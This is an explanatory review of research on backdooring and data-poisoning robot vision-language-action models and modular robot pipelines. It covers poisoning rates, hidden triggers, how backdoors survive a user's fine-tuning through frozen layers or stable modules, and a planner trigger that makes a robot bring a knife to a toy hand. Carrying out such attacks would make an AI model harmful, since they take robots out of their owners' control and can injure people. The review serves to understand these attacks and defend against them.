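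This is a simplification, since a model learns less from the hundredth repetition of an episode than from the first. But it means that the "near-constant number" claim could hold for a developer who trains longer on a bigger dataset and fail for one who doesn't.

The robot experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned episodes or their share of the data matters more. Bühler and Schutera kept the clean data at 320 episodes, so the number and the share of poisoned ones rose together. Guo and colleagues, who used 100 real recordings per task, also varied the poisoning rate without testing much larger datasets. DropVLA's word triggers worked reliably at a 5% poisoning rate, but it is equally hard to translate that into a number for a larger dataset. A decisive test would keep three poisoned episodes and raise the clean ones from 320 to 3,200 and then 32,000. Nobody has published a test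 at that scale.

Even in language models, 250 documents may also be too few for more demanding behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested simple effects such as gibberish and a switch from English to German, and they did not test whether these survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) covers backdoors for models that act as agents. When poisoned documents made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the training data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. These were single training runs, and the number of poisoned documents fell along with the share, so the result doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues. It does suggest that an attacker cannot assume a few hundred examples will be enough for every purpose, and moving a robot arm through a task is closer to acting as an agent than to producing gibberish.

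### What the small percentages measure

Several other studies report successful attacks with 1% to 3% of the data poisoned, but the attackers' capabilities differ greatly between studies.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made robots complete an attacker-chosen task by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations. In one LIBERO suite, they replaced five of the 500 demonstrations. The trigger in that suite was a cup, and when it was in view, the robot was meant to ignore its instruction and put the cup on a plate. Across four VLAs and four suites, robots completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2% of rollouts.

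This attacker also controls the training. Huang and colleagues adjusted the trigger object's appearance to suit the victim's model. They also trained separate sets of weights on the clean and poisoned demonstrations, then merged them at the end. A malicious training service or model publisher could do this, but someone who only uploads recordings could not. When the researchers tested older attacks with the same 1% of poisoned data, mixed with the clean data in the usual way, BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task in 15.5% of rollouts and GoBA in 13%. GoBA's own paper reported at least 95% on π0.

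Those weaker results are a better guide to what a data contributor could achieve. With 1% of the data poisoned, GoBA still made the robot fail its proper task in about 80% of rollouts, while unattacked models failed in about 13% with the trigger object present. The handful of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make the robot approach the trigger object nearly every time, but not enough to teach it to carry, release and set down the object reliably.

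Part of the improvement came from the trigger object itself. On one model and suite, the specially prepared object with a single shared set of weights gave 68.8%, while an ordinary object with the special training gave 20.4%. Because base models are public, a data contributor might be able to prepare such an object in advance. Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who could only supply data.

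They tested the full method on a real arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. In 80 triggered attempts, the robot completed the attacker's task 46 times and failed its assigned task 72 times. The policy apparently had eight poisoned demonstrations to learn from, because it handled all four tasks and the attacker's goal was the same in each. Without the trigger, the backdoored robot succeeded at its ordinary tasks in 48 of 80 attempts, against 50 for a clean one, so its owner would have had little reason for suspicion.

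An attacker who contributes data can do better when the goal is a single action. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained a small network to drive a simulated racing car by imitation. They added a small coloured patch to some of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated. This is a "clean-label" attack, which changes the images but not the recorded actions, so a reviewer who checked only the driving would find nothing wrong.

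Adding a patch to 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of all frames, was enough to make the policy accelerate 96% of the time when the patch appeared, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Ordinary driving scores hardly changed. The task made the attack easier because there were only five possible actions and the demonstrator was accelerating in nearly half the frames. These percentages cannot be compared with Huang and colleagues' 1%, which counts whole demonstrations rather than frames that an attacker could spread over many recordings.

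Control over one action was not always enough to do damage. Kalra and colleagues showed the policy the patch 100 times per drive. Doing this at random moments cut the average score only from 833 to 795, but doing it when the policy was confident of some other action cut the average to −4,732. Timing the patch this way requires access to the policy's outputs and camera images while the car is driving, which a poisoned dataset does not give an attacker.

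*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; later presented at ICML 2026) demonstrates SCAB, an attack that poisons training data without editing any of it. SCAB targets reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers sometimes download a ready-made opponent for their policy to practise against. SCAB's malicious opponent plays normally most of the time but occasionally stands still for a few moves as a signal. If the learner happens to respond with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. This raises the learner's score, so it comes to associate that response with winning.

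The attack's success depended heavily on the game and the network. With 3% corruption, it peaked at 91.3% in the Atari game Boxing, against a network with a memory of earlier moves. Success was 35% against a network without that memory in the same game, and ranged from 31% to 48% in Pong. The 3% setting controls how often the opponent starts its signal, so it has no direct equivalent in a set of recordings. At that setting, poisoning also lowered one Pong policy's normal score from 18.9 to 15.3, which a developer with a clean policy for comparison might notice.

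SCAB would matter less for an arm that learns only from demonstrations, because it has no opponent to corrupt it, than for robots that practise in simulation alongside downloaded agents, such as virtual pedestrians or partner robots. A developer who inspected every frame of that simulated training would see only legal moves.

### Why poisoned data ruined the robot in BadVLA

These results seem to conflict with *BadVLA*, in which ordinary data poisoning failed completely. As a baseline for its own method, *BadVLA* added a fixed visual trigger to some images, paired those images with random movements, and mixed them with clean data. The resulting OpenVLA models scored 0% on all four LIBERO suites, with and without the trigger. Bühler and Schutera's robot, by contrast, kept its ordinary ability and failed only when triggered.

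One difference is what the poisoned examples told the robot to do. OpenVLA chooses each of an action's seven numbers from 256 possible values, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded value. If the recorded value is always the same, the model can learn to give it a probability near 1, and the penalty falls towards zero. If the values are random, the best the model can do is give each a probability of 1/256, for an average penalty of

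−ln(1/256) ≈ 5.5

No amount of training reduces this on fresh examples, so the poisoned data keeps disturbing the weights without teaching anything. (This assumes that every poisoned example in *BadVLA* had its own random movement. The paper's wording would also fit a single random movement used throughout.)

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of these labels with SmolVLA on their five real tasks, poisoning 10% of the data. With random movements as labels, clean success averaged 75% and the trigger caused failure in 71% of attempts. Replacing each correct movement with its reverse instead gave every poisoned recording a consistent pattern. Clean success was then 91%, about the same as for an unpoisoned model, and the trigger caused failure in 90% of attempts. Random labels can't by themselves explain a score of zero, because Guo and colleagues' robot still succeeded in three-quarters of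 clean attempts.

*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further cause, called gradient interference. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. Two nearly identical images, one with the trigger and one without, require different movements from the robot, so their gradients may point in opposing directions. Chen and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For a version of BadVLA's attack adapted to data poisoning, the similarity between clean and backdoor gradients settled at about −0.4.

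Their own attack adds faint changes to the poisoned images to bring the similarity close to zero. It works with 5% of the data poisoned, or one to three demonstrations per task. The table compares their results with the others.

| Study and model | Movement paired with the trigger | Success without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* baseline, OpenVLA | Random | 0% | 0% task success |
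| Guo and colleagues, SmolVLA | Random | 69–79% | Task failed in 68–76% |
| Guo and colleagues, SmolVLA | Reverse of the correct one | 90–92% | Task failed in 89–92% |
| Chen and colleagues, simple patch attack, OpenVLA | Chosen by the attacker | 4.5–5.2% | Attacker's action in 0.8–1.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, own attack without the faint changes, OpenVLA | Chosen by the attacker | 88.1% | Attacker's action in 3.2% |
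| Chen and colleagues, full attack, OpenVLA | Chosen by the attacker | 89–90% | Attacker's action in 84–86% |
| Bühler and Schutera, SmolVLA | One fixed pose | About 50%, as without poison | 0% task success |

Interference explains a weak backdoor better than it explains a ruined robot. Suppose that clean and poisoned gradients are equally long, and that 5% of the examples are poisoned. The combined push in the direction of the clean task is

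0.95 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.93

so the robot goes on learning its job almost as fast as before. The push in the direction of the backdoor is

0.05 − 0.95 × 0.4 = −0.33

so training works against the backdoor, at least until the model has learned the clean task and its clean gradients shrink. For the poison to cancel out the clean learning, its gradients would have to be nearly 48 times as long.

The result without the faint changes fits this calculation. The backdoor hardly formed, and the robot still succeeded 88.1% of the time. But the simple patch attack, which is described almost identically, left the robot succeeding about 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested the two attacks on different LIBERO suites, but the robot that kept working had the longer and usually harder tasks. They argue that the patch attack's large training error rules out an implementation mistake, but a badly configured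 training run would produce the same large error.

Huang and colleagues also found that gradients conflicted, with an average similarity of about −0.1, when they trained one set of weights on mixed data. That model still succeeded at 89.2% of its ordinary tasks, and OpenVLA kept most of its ordinary ability under BackdoorVLA. Simply mixing the data evidently doesn't have to ruin a robot's normal performance.

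Kalra and colleagues' attack on a racing car supports the same conclusion. They put the patch only on frames where accelerating was correct, so no labels conflicted. Driving scores held up until they had patched at least 70% of those frames.

BadVLA's zeros therefore most likely come from a combination of random movements and something specific to how the comparison was set up. They are weak evidence that data poisoning fails against VLAs, and a developer shouldn't expect poisoned recordings to damage the robot's performance enough to be noticed.

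## Can a backdoor in a downloaded model survive the developer's own training?

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning almost intact if the attacker puts it in parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes. In simulation, robots with such a backdoor still failed nearly every time the trigger appeared after training on clean recordings of new tasks. Backdoors in other parts of the model faded, though not always completely. The evidence from real robots is weaker, because the arm in the main experiment usually failed even without the trigger.

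The attacker here publishes the base model. The user, such as the packing firm, fine-tunes it only to teach the robot its job, so any removal of the backdoor is a side effect.

If the trigger appears in none of the firm's demonstrations, nothing in the training pushes the model to correct its response to it. The response changes only because fine-tuning moves the weights for other reasons. For small movements,

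change in the triggered response ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ · Δθᵢ

where Δθᵢ is the change in the weights of part i of the model, and gᵢ measures how strongly the triggered response depends on those weights. A part that the firm freezes has Δθᵢ = 0, so whatever the attacker put there stays exactly as it was.

### BadVLA and the robot's perception

*BadVLA* (NeurIPS 2025) describes an attack on how a robot represents what it sees. The attacker first trains only the model's perception part, which in OpenVLA is the layer that passes the image encoder's output to the language model.

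This training aims to keep the layer's output for an ordinary image, known as the image's features, close to what an uncompromised copy of the model produces. It also aims to move the features of the same image with the trigger added as far as possible from the ordinary ones. The attacker then freezes the layer and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations only.

The attacker never shows the robot a harmful movement, so someone inspecting the demonstrations would find no wrong movements in them. The rest of the model learns to act on ordinary features, and its output becomes erratic when the trigger produces features unlike any in its training data. The arm starts normally and gradually drifts away from its target. The attacker cannot control what the robot does instead of its task.

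*BadVLA* reports that the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, to 0.21 after the perception training. Without the part of the training that pushes these features apart, the average ASR fell from 98.8% to 1.2%, which is good evidence that the separation makes the backdoor work.

The complete attack reached average ASRs across the four LIBERO suites of 98.3% with a block of pixels as the trigger, 97.8% with a mug and 96.1% with a stick. Without the trigger, the backdoored models completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, about as many as clean models. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 rollouts per suite, so a true success rate of a few percent could still be reported as 0%.

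Without the clean training at the end, the robot failed every task whether or not the trigger was present. Clean training therefore restored the robot's ordinary skills but left the backdoor in place. The backdoor persisted in a sense, but the attacker had arranged this by freezing the layer it depended on.

*BadVLA* also tested what happens when a user trains the model further. The researchers backdoored models on one LIBERO suite, then fine-tuned them on each of the other three. The models scored 0% on the new suites before fine-tuning and completed 70% to 100% of the clean tasks afterwards. The average ASR was between 90.6% and 97.9%, depending on the original suite, but each average includes the result on that suite, which involved no further training. Without those results, the average over the remaining twelve combinations is 93%.

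Even 93% understates how well the backdoor lasted, because ASR also falls when a model does worse on clean tasks. One model completed only 70% of the clean tasks in its new suite, against 98.3% for a model without the backdoor. If it failed every task with the trigger present, its ASR would be 70/98.3, or 71.2%, which is the figure in the paper. The other eleven figures are also consistent with a robot that never completed a triggered task, so on this evidence learning a new suite did not weaken the backdoor.

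### INFUSE and the parts that barely change

Zhou and colleagues, in *Inject Once Survive Later*, looked first for the parts of a model that users leave nearly unchanged. Their attack is called INFUSE, for "injection into fine-tune-insensitive modules". They fine-tuned a clean copy of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, on the four LIBERO suites and on real-world recordings. They then compared each part of the model before and after, using three measures:

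- the average change in the part's weights
- the same change, with more importance given to weights that strongly affect the model's errors
- the change in the part's output when its input stays the same

The image encoder, the language model and the layer between them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head, which outputs the movements, and the small layer that reads the arm's joint positions.

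The ratio measures only how much the weights change, and a large part of the model can alter its behaviour through many tiny changes. The ratio may also depend on the training method. *BadVLA*, for instance, used LoRA, a common method that saves memory by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. If a user adapts the vision and language parts through LoRA but trains the action head in full, the action head will change more. A user who trained every part to the same extent might find a smaller gap.

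Zhou and colleagues then trained only the stable parts, with the rest of the model frozen, on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations. The poisoned ones paired an everyday object, such as a mug, with wrong movements. They did this on LIBERO's collection of 90 short tasks, then fine-tuned the model as a user would, on clean demonstrations from the four usual suites. For comparison, they also planted the same kind of backdoor once in the whole model and once in only the parts that change most.

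| Where the backdoor was | Clean success after fine-tuning | Success with the trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable parts only | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| Whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Parts that change most | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |

All the figures are averages over the four suites. The robot in the last row had hardly any backdoor left. Its 10.8% ASR comes mostly from the formula, which compares the triggered robot with a clean model and so counts a general loss of skill as part of the attack. On LIBERO-Object, this robot did slightly better with the trigger (77.5%) than without it (76.0%), yet its ASR was 15.3%.

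It is harder to say whether fine-tuning erased that backdoor, because the comparison gives results only after the clean training, and the backdoor may never have formed properly. The action head works from the output of the vision and language parts, not from the camera image. If a mug hardly changes that output, training the action head to react to one may achieve little. The whole-model result is better evidence, because that attack could change everything INFUSE changed and still lost more than half its effect. The attacker's training apparently spread the backdoor into weights that the user's training then overwrote.

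INFUSE also worked on two other models. On π0.5, a successor to π0, its average ASR after clean fine-tuning was 85.9%. The weakest result was on the LIBERO-Spatial suite, where the robot completed 20.6% of its tasks with the trigger in view. On SpatialVLA, the average was 91.7% over four tasks with a simulated WidowX arm, but three of those tasks are weak evidence because a model without the backdoor completed only 17% to 29% of attempts at them. The fourth, putting an aubergine in a basket, is stronger evidence because the backdoored robot succeeded 96% of the time without the trigger and never with it.

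A separate team, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), got even stronger results in *TrustVLA* when they reproduced INFUSE on OpenVLA by following its published procedure. After clean fine-tuning, they ran 500 rollouts with the trigger on each of the four suites. The robot failed all 2,000, but it completed 93% to 98% of tasks without the trigger.

This supports the claim that the backdoor lasts, but the fine-tuning may have been an easy test. Fu and colleagues report scores from before the user's training for two suites, and the poisoned model already completed 96.6% and 99.0% of its clean tasks on them. It had probably trained on those suites already, since the models in *BadVLA* scored nothing on suites they had not seen. When a model already performs well, training on more clean demonstrations is likely to change its weights little. Zhou and colleagues' own experiment was a harder test because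 the user's tasks were new.

All these tests measure how often the robot fails, not whether it still makes the particular wrong movement the attacker trained into it. Zhou and colleagues plotted one arm's path and found that clean fine-tuning had partly corrected the deviation, though the arm still went clearly off course. Fine-tuning may therefore barely affect an attack meant only to make the robot fail, but it could weaken one that depends on a precise movement.

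### Why two papers disagree about BadVLA

Zhou and colleagues also tested BadVLA's attack against clean fine-tuning, with very different results from those in the original paper.

| Test of BadVLA after clean fine-tuning | Clean success | Success with the trigger | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*'s own, OpenVLA, new suites only | 70–100% | About 0% | 93% |
| Zhou and colleagues', OpenVLA | 75.5–95.5% | 54.0–67.8% | 31.7% |
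| Zhou and colleagues', π0.5 | 82.0–91.6% | 20.4–66.8% | 45.2% |

The papers use the same formula for attack success rate (ASR), so the definition doesn't explain why their results differ. Light training doesn't explain why the backdoor survived in *BadVLA* either, because its models' success rate on the new tasks rose from 0% to at least 70%.

The backdoor may have survived because *BadVLA* froze the compromised connecting layer during the further training, which would have preserved the part of the model the backdoor depends on. A user who trained that layer could get a different result. *BadVLA* reports that it froze everything except that layer in the first stage of building the attack, and only that layer in the second. It doesn't report what it froze when it trained the finished model on a new suite. The simplest procedure would have been to repeat the clean stage of the attack with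 the new data, which would have left the compromised layer frozen. The backdoor didn't weaken in any of the twelve cases, which fits this explanation well.

Zhou and colleagues' main text doesn't say which parts their simulated user trained either. But the vision and language parts changed a little in their stability measurements, so they weren't frozen in at least those runs. If the simulated user followed the same procedure, BadVLA's layer could change during training.

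This explanation is weakened by Zhou and colleagues' finding that the connecting layer is one of the stable parts, since by their account a backdoor there should survive. Even a small change may be enough to damage BadVLA's backdoor, however. BadVLA alters a single layer and relies on the rest of the model failing to process the unusual features that result, so a slight change to that layer might bring the features back within the range the model can handle. INFUSE also trains the language model, so the response to the trigger is learned and doesn't depend on such a failure.

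The triggers probably differed too. The scores in *BadVLA*'s fine-tuning test match those for its block of pixels, which looks much the same in every frame. Zhou and colleagues used objects, whose appearance changes as the camera or arm moves. They also had to rebuild BadVLA's attack for a different starting point, the 90 short tasks, and a rebuilt attack can be weaker than the original. Fu and colleagues also reproduced BadVLA and got 100% on OpenVLA, but they didn't fine-tune the model afterwards, so their result doesn't show whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

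A direct test would be to fine-tune the same backdoored model twice on the same clean demonstrations, once with the connecting layer frozen and once with it trainable. Neither paper reports such a comparison. Until then, the safest conclusion is that BadVLA's backdoor can survive in full when the user's training leaves the compromised layer unchanged, and may weaken considerably otherwise.

Even in Zhou and colleagues' results, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Their fine-tuned OpenVLA models completed 87% of tasks on average without the trigger and 62% with it. On one suite with π0.5, the trigger cut the completion rate from 89.8% to 20.4%.

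Freezing parts of a model during fine-tuning is also ordinary, as SmolVLA shows. A malicious publisher could encourage it by releasing the model with a fine-tuning script that freezes the parts containing the backdoor by default. Zhou and colleagues criticise *BadVLA* for assuming that the attacker can influence the user's training, but such a script would give a publisher some of that influence without access to the user's computers.

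### Persistence on a real arm

The main result for real robots comes from Zhou and colleagues, who measured an average attack success rate of 79.8% for INFUSE on a Franka arm running OpenVLA-OFT after fine-tuning on clean data. The arm did not perform its tasks very well.

| Task | Honest model, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
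| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |

Averaged over the tasks, the clean model succeeded in 29.3% of attempts. The backdoored model succeeded in 28.3% without the trigger and 5.3% with it. The trigger therefore caused about 23 more failures per 100 attempts, and another 72 would have failed anyway. The attack success rate was highest on the task where the arm performed worst, and there the trigger reduced successes by only 16 per 100 attempts.

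The effect looks real. The model without the backdoor did almost as well with the trigger object in view (29.0%) as without it, so the object wasn't simply distracting the arm. The percentages are all whole numbers, which would fit 100 attempts per condition. With that many attempts, a fall from 18 successes to 2 is very unlikely to be chance.

The experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive in a robot good enough to use. The arm dropped or missed the object four times out of five, so a firm would collect more demonstrations and train it for longer before putting it to work, which would move the weights further. The simulated robots completed 95% of their tasks and still failed when triggered, which gives some reason to think that the backdoor would last. But a simulator's images are much more uniform than a workshop's, and the vision part may have to change more to handle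 real images.

Fu and colleagues tested BadVLA's attack on a more capable arm. With a clean π0.5 model, the arm put berries in a bowl in 26 of 30 attempts and completed a block task in all 30. With the backdoored model, it succeeded 17 and 28 times without the trigger, and only once at each task with it. So a backdoor can disable a capable physical robot, though the nine extra failures with the berries might have made a careful buyer suspicious. Fu and colleagues did not fine-tune the backdoored model further before this test, so the only real-robot evidence that a backdoor can survive a user's training comes from an arm that performed poorly.

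### What would make fine-tuning a better cleanser?

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train for longer, but the little evidence available is discouraging. Huang and colleagues, whose attack makes a robot complete a whole task chosen by the attacker, fine-tuned one of their backdoored OpenVLA-OFT models on clean data for 1,000 and for 5,000 steps.

| Clean fine-tuning | Ordinary tasks completed, no trigger | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Second figure as a share of the first |
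|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% | 91% |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% | 82% |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% | 81% |

The last column roughly adjusts for the robot's declining skill. By that measure, the backdoor lost some of its strength in the first 1,000 steps and almost none in the next 4,000. Those later steps harmed the robot's ordinary work about as much as they harmed the attack. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute part of the decline to a general loss of ability. But the test covered one model on one suite, and the model was already good at the tasks. A firm teaching its robot something new would change the weights more in the same number of steps.

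The experiment is also the best evidence on whether a backdoor can still make the robot do what the attacker chose, rather than simply fail, after further training. The chosen behaviour mostly survived, at least after this short period of training. The robot still approached the attacker's object, picked it up and set it down in the right place nearly three-quarters of the time.

The firm could also train the vision and language parts more heavily, since INFUSE puts the backdoor there. But those parts are the main reason to download a base model. They contain what it learned from far more data than the firm has, and fifty demonstrations of cups and boxes can't replace that. Heavy training on so little data may erase the model's general knowledge before it erases the backdoor.

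Clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place, or remove it but ruin the model's ordinary performance. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports both outcomes in vision-language models that don't control robots. On LLaVA, the ASR stayed above 83% for five of six attacks after clean fine-tuning. On Qwen3-VL, one attack's ASR fell to 0.2%, but the score for ordinary performance fell from 83.6 to 8.7. The paper proposes OrthoPurify, which uses a short clean fine-tuning run on 64 examples to help find the directions in the weights that the backdoor has taken over, and then removes only those. This brought the ASR to 0% in every setting tested and usually preserved ordinary performance. It hasn't been shown to work on a VLA, where a small error in the output can grow over hundreds of movements.

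Changing the demonstrations might help more than changing the amount of training. Fine-tuning on clean data is poor at removing a backdoor mainly because the trigger never appears in the data. If the firm recorded some demonstrations with a mug on the table and the arm doing its job correctly, a model that misbehaved when a mug was present would make large errors on them, and fine-tuning would train against the backdoor. The firm doesn't know the trigger, but it could scatter many everyday objects around the workspace, vary the wording of its instructions and start the arm from different poses. This would also make the robot more reliable in general, so it would be useful even if the model had no backdoor.

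None of these studies tried this on a backdoored robot. It could fail if the attacker chooses a trigger that varied recordings are unlikely to include, such as an object few people own or a combination of cues. The model might also learn to ignore a mug on the firm's own table but still react to one elsewhere.

Fine-tuning for a very different robot is a harder test, and these studies barely cover it. The closest example is INFUSE's experiment with SpatialVLA, which used LIBERO's simulated Franka arm for the poisoned training and recordings from a WidowX for the clean training. The backdoor survived, but both robots are single arms with a gripper. A two-armed or walking robot would need new outputs and often new camera positions, so the vision and language parts might have to change much more. Alternatively, the developer might freeze those parts and replace only the action head, and a backdoor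 like INFUSE's would then pass to the new robot with its weights unchanged. The new action head would never have learned the attacker's movements, and it is unknown whether the backdoor's signal would cause anything worse than confused behavior.

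## Can one compromised component take over the whole robot?

One compromised component can redirect a whole robot if later components act on its output without checking it against the owner's instruction. Researchers have made robots handle the wrong object by tampering with the planner or by adding a single module in front of the vision software. But on real robot arms, the attacks also depended on the other components working properly, and they often didn't.

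The VLAs described so far are end-to-end, meaning that a single network does the whole job. A modular robot typically splits the job among a language model that plans the steps, a vision-language model that finds the objects, and a controller that moves the arm. A developer can assemble such a robot from ready-made parts without training any of them. A backdoor in one of these parts is then more likely to survive, because the part never undergoes the fine-tuning that might weaken the backdoor.

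### How a false output passes for a valid one

Suppose the packing firm builds a modular robot and tells it to put the cup in the box. The planner writes the steps and sends the names of the two objects to the vision model, which sends their positions to the controller. The table shows what happens if a tampered component between the planner and the vision model swaps the names.

| Stage | Normal output | Output after the swap | Why the next stage accepts it |
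|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Steps for moving one object into another, with the names "cup" and "box" | The same | It is correct |
| Tampered component | "cup", "box" | "box", "cup" | Both names match objects in view |
| Vision model | Position of the cup, then of the box | Position of the box, then of the cup | Both positions are accurate and within reach |
| Controller | Arm puts the cup in the box | Arm grips the box and moves it to the cup | There is no later stage |

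The vision model and the controller work correctly here. Checking the format of each message, or whether the arm can reach each position, would not reveal the swap. Comparing the movement with the original instruction would reveal it, but in this design neither the vision model nor the controller receives that instruction.

*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) shows, using a small robot car, that a false output doesn't always get through. The attacker publishes a LoRA adapter, a set of weights for developers to add to a language model. The adapter is meant to make the car turn left whenever the user's instruction contains the phrase "robot car", whatever the user asked for.

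In the first version, they trained the model to state the wrong action in words. The trigger changed the stated action, but the robot's software then prompted the model again for a command in JSON, the structured text format that the control program reads. The model generally followed the user's original instruction when it wrote that command, so the car moved correctly. In the second version, they poisoned the JSON commands. The car then turned left in about 83% of triggered trials, averaged over four language models, and accuracy on ordinary commands stayed above 93%.

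The first attack failed because the later step still had access to the user's request. This is weak protection, since an attacker who knows the command format can poison the request instead. The attack also required poisoning about 300 of the 800 training examples, which an adapter's publisher can do easily but a contributor to a shared dataset could not.

### TrojanRobot's extra module

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an early attack on a real modular robot arm in *TrojanRobot*. They argue that ordinary data poisoning is poorly suited to attacking such robots. Developers choose vision models with very different designs, so a poisoning method made for one may not work on another. Many of the models also run on servers owned by companies such as OpenAI, where an attacker can't reach the training data. Poisoning a single model also makes no use of the messages that pass between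 modules.

They therefore left the robot's own models unchanged and added another one between the planner and the vision model. The added model receives the camera image and the names of the objects in the task. It passes the names on unchanged unless the trigger object is in view, in which case it alters them in one of three ways. It can swap them, so that "put rubbish in bin" becomes "put bin in rubbish", repeat one name, so that nothing moves, or replace the destination with something the attacker chose, such as a person.

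Wang and colleagues built two versions of the extra module. For one, they fine-tuned a small vision-language model on 270 examples. For the other, they gave GPT-4o written instructions without further training. The GPT-4o version is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because the model itself is uncompromised and the malicious behavior comes entirely from its instructions. Anyone who could read those instructions would discover the attack.

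They tested the attacks on a UR3e arm with 18 everyday instructions and four different vision models.

| Change to the object names | Module made the intended change | Real arm carried it out: average (range over vision models) | Simulated robots: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, small fine-tuned model | 31% | 17% (9–24%) | Not tested |
| Swap, GPT-4o | 78% | 35% (17–50%) | 86% |
| Repeat one name, GPT-4o | 78% | 56% (33–74%) | 86% |
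| Replace the destination, GPT-4o | 100% | 44% (0–83%) | 90% |

The last row shows how much an attack's success depends on the rest of the robot. In a separate test on images from the arm's camera, GPT-4o replaced the destination every time, yet the arm carried out the attacker's version in only 44% of attempts. With the best vision model, the arm completed 89% of ordinary tasks and the attack worked 83% of the time. With the worst, the arm completed 31% of ordinary tasks and the attack never worked. The simulated robots were more capable, completing 82% of their ordinary tasks on average, and attacks on them succeeded far more often.

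The 56% for repeating one name is probably too high, because the unmodified arm failed about 41% of its ordinary tasks and some of those failures would also have left every object where it was. The results don't include a count of such failures without the extra module.

The swap attack with GPT-4o also lowered the arm's success on ordinary tasks from 59% to 50%. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for the trigger, a blue block, which may explain part of the drop. An owner would see a robot that occasionally mixes up its instructions.

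The attacker must be able to insert the module into the robot's software. Wang and colleagues assume that the victim hires an outside company to assemble that software, and that this company is the attacker. The company could also alter the robot's commands with ordinary code, as a malicious software maintainer could. The experiment shows, however, that the attacker needs no access to the weights or training data of the robot's own models, and can use a common object as the trigger.

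### MuTRAP and the plastic hand

The robot mentioned earlier that "cut" a model hand had a compromised planner. *Robo-Troj* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) first described the attack. The Binghamton University team renamed it MuTRAP for the version presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026.

Many robots can share one language model on a server, and each adapts it with a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers that goes into the model along with the user's words. Al Nahian and colleagues put the backdoor in the soft prompt and left the language model unchanged, so a firm that verified the model's checksum would find nothing wrong. The soft prompt contains at most a few hundred thousand numbers, whereas Llama-2-7B, one of the models they tested, has about seven billion.

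The attacker either supplies the household data used to train the soft prompt or runs the training. Al Nahian and colleagues used 5,000 examples from VirtualHome, a simulated home with everyday tasks and step-by-step plans. They altered some examples so that a trigger word in the request would produce a plan with three harmful steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. The table gives their results for three language models.

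| Language model | Harmful steps produced with a trigger word | Ordinary tasks completed, clean soft prompt | Ordinary tasks completed, compromised soft prompt, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 100% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 99.6–99.9% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.9% | 68.8% | 70.7% |

The second column gives partial credit. A plan in which the robot finds and grabs a knife but cuts nothing would score two-thirds. This makes little difference here, because even at the lowest score, 99.6%, the share of plans with all three steps must be at least

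1 − 3 × 0.004 = 0.988

or 98.8%. When the team ran triggered plans in the simulator, the harmful behaviour occurred every time.

The average success rate on ordinary tasks hides large changes on individual tasks. With Llama-2-7B, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5% after the attack, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Differences between training runs may explain much of this. An owner who could compare the planner with a clean one might notice the drop on one task, but would see no sign of a problem in the overall score.

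The "Mu" in MuTRAP stands for "multi-trigger" because one soft prompt can hold several trigger words. In one test, two words produced two different harmful plans, each with a score of 99.1%. The team searched for trigger words that the model would reliably tell apart from other words, which made the attack stealthier. With ten triggers taken from earlier research or picked at random, unrelated words set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6% of cases, compared with 2.5% for ten triggers from the search.

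For the physical test, they used a UR5e arm on a Segway base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand on a table. The robot put an apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and brought it to the hand. As in the cup example, each step was a valid command for the controller, and "cut" followed by "hand" has the same form as "cut" followed by "apple". The team presented this as a demonstration and gave no success rate for it. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, the project's web page, has one harmful and one ordinary run on the real robot.

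Al Nahian and colleagues left the language model's weights unchanged, but Popular Science and Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* both wrongly place the backdoor in the language model itself. Gadget also introduces the work by naming ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although the team tested only openly available models with at most 8 billion parameters. Both outlets give the trigger as "CF". The 2025 paper uses "cf" in the robot test, but its main example of a trigger for cutting the hand is "herical". The paper also lists "cf" among the triggers from earlier research, so the robot test probably didn't use a word from the team's own search.

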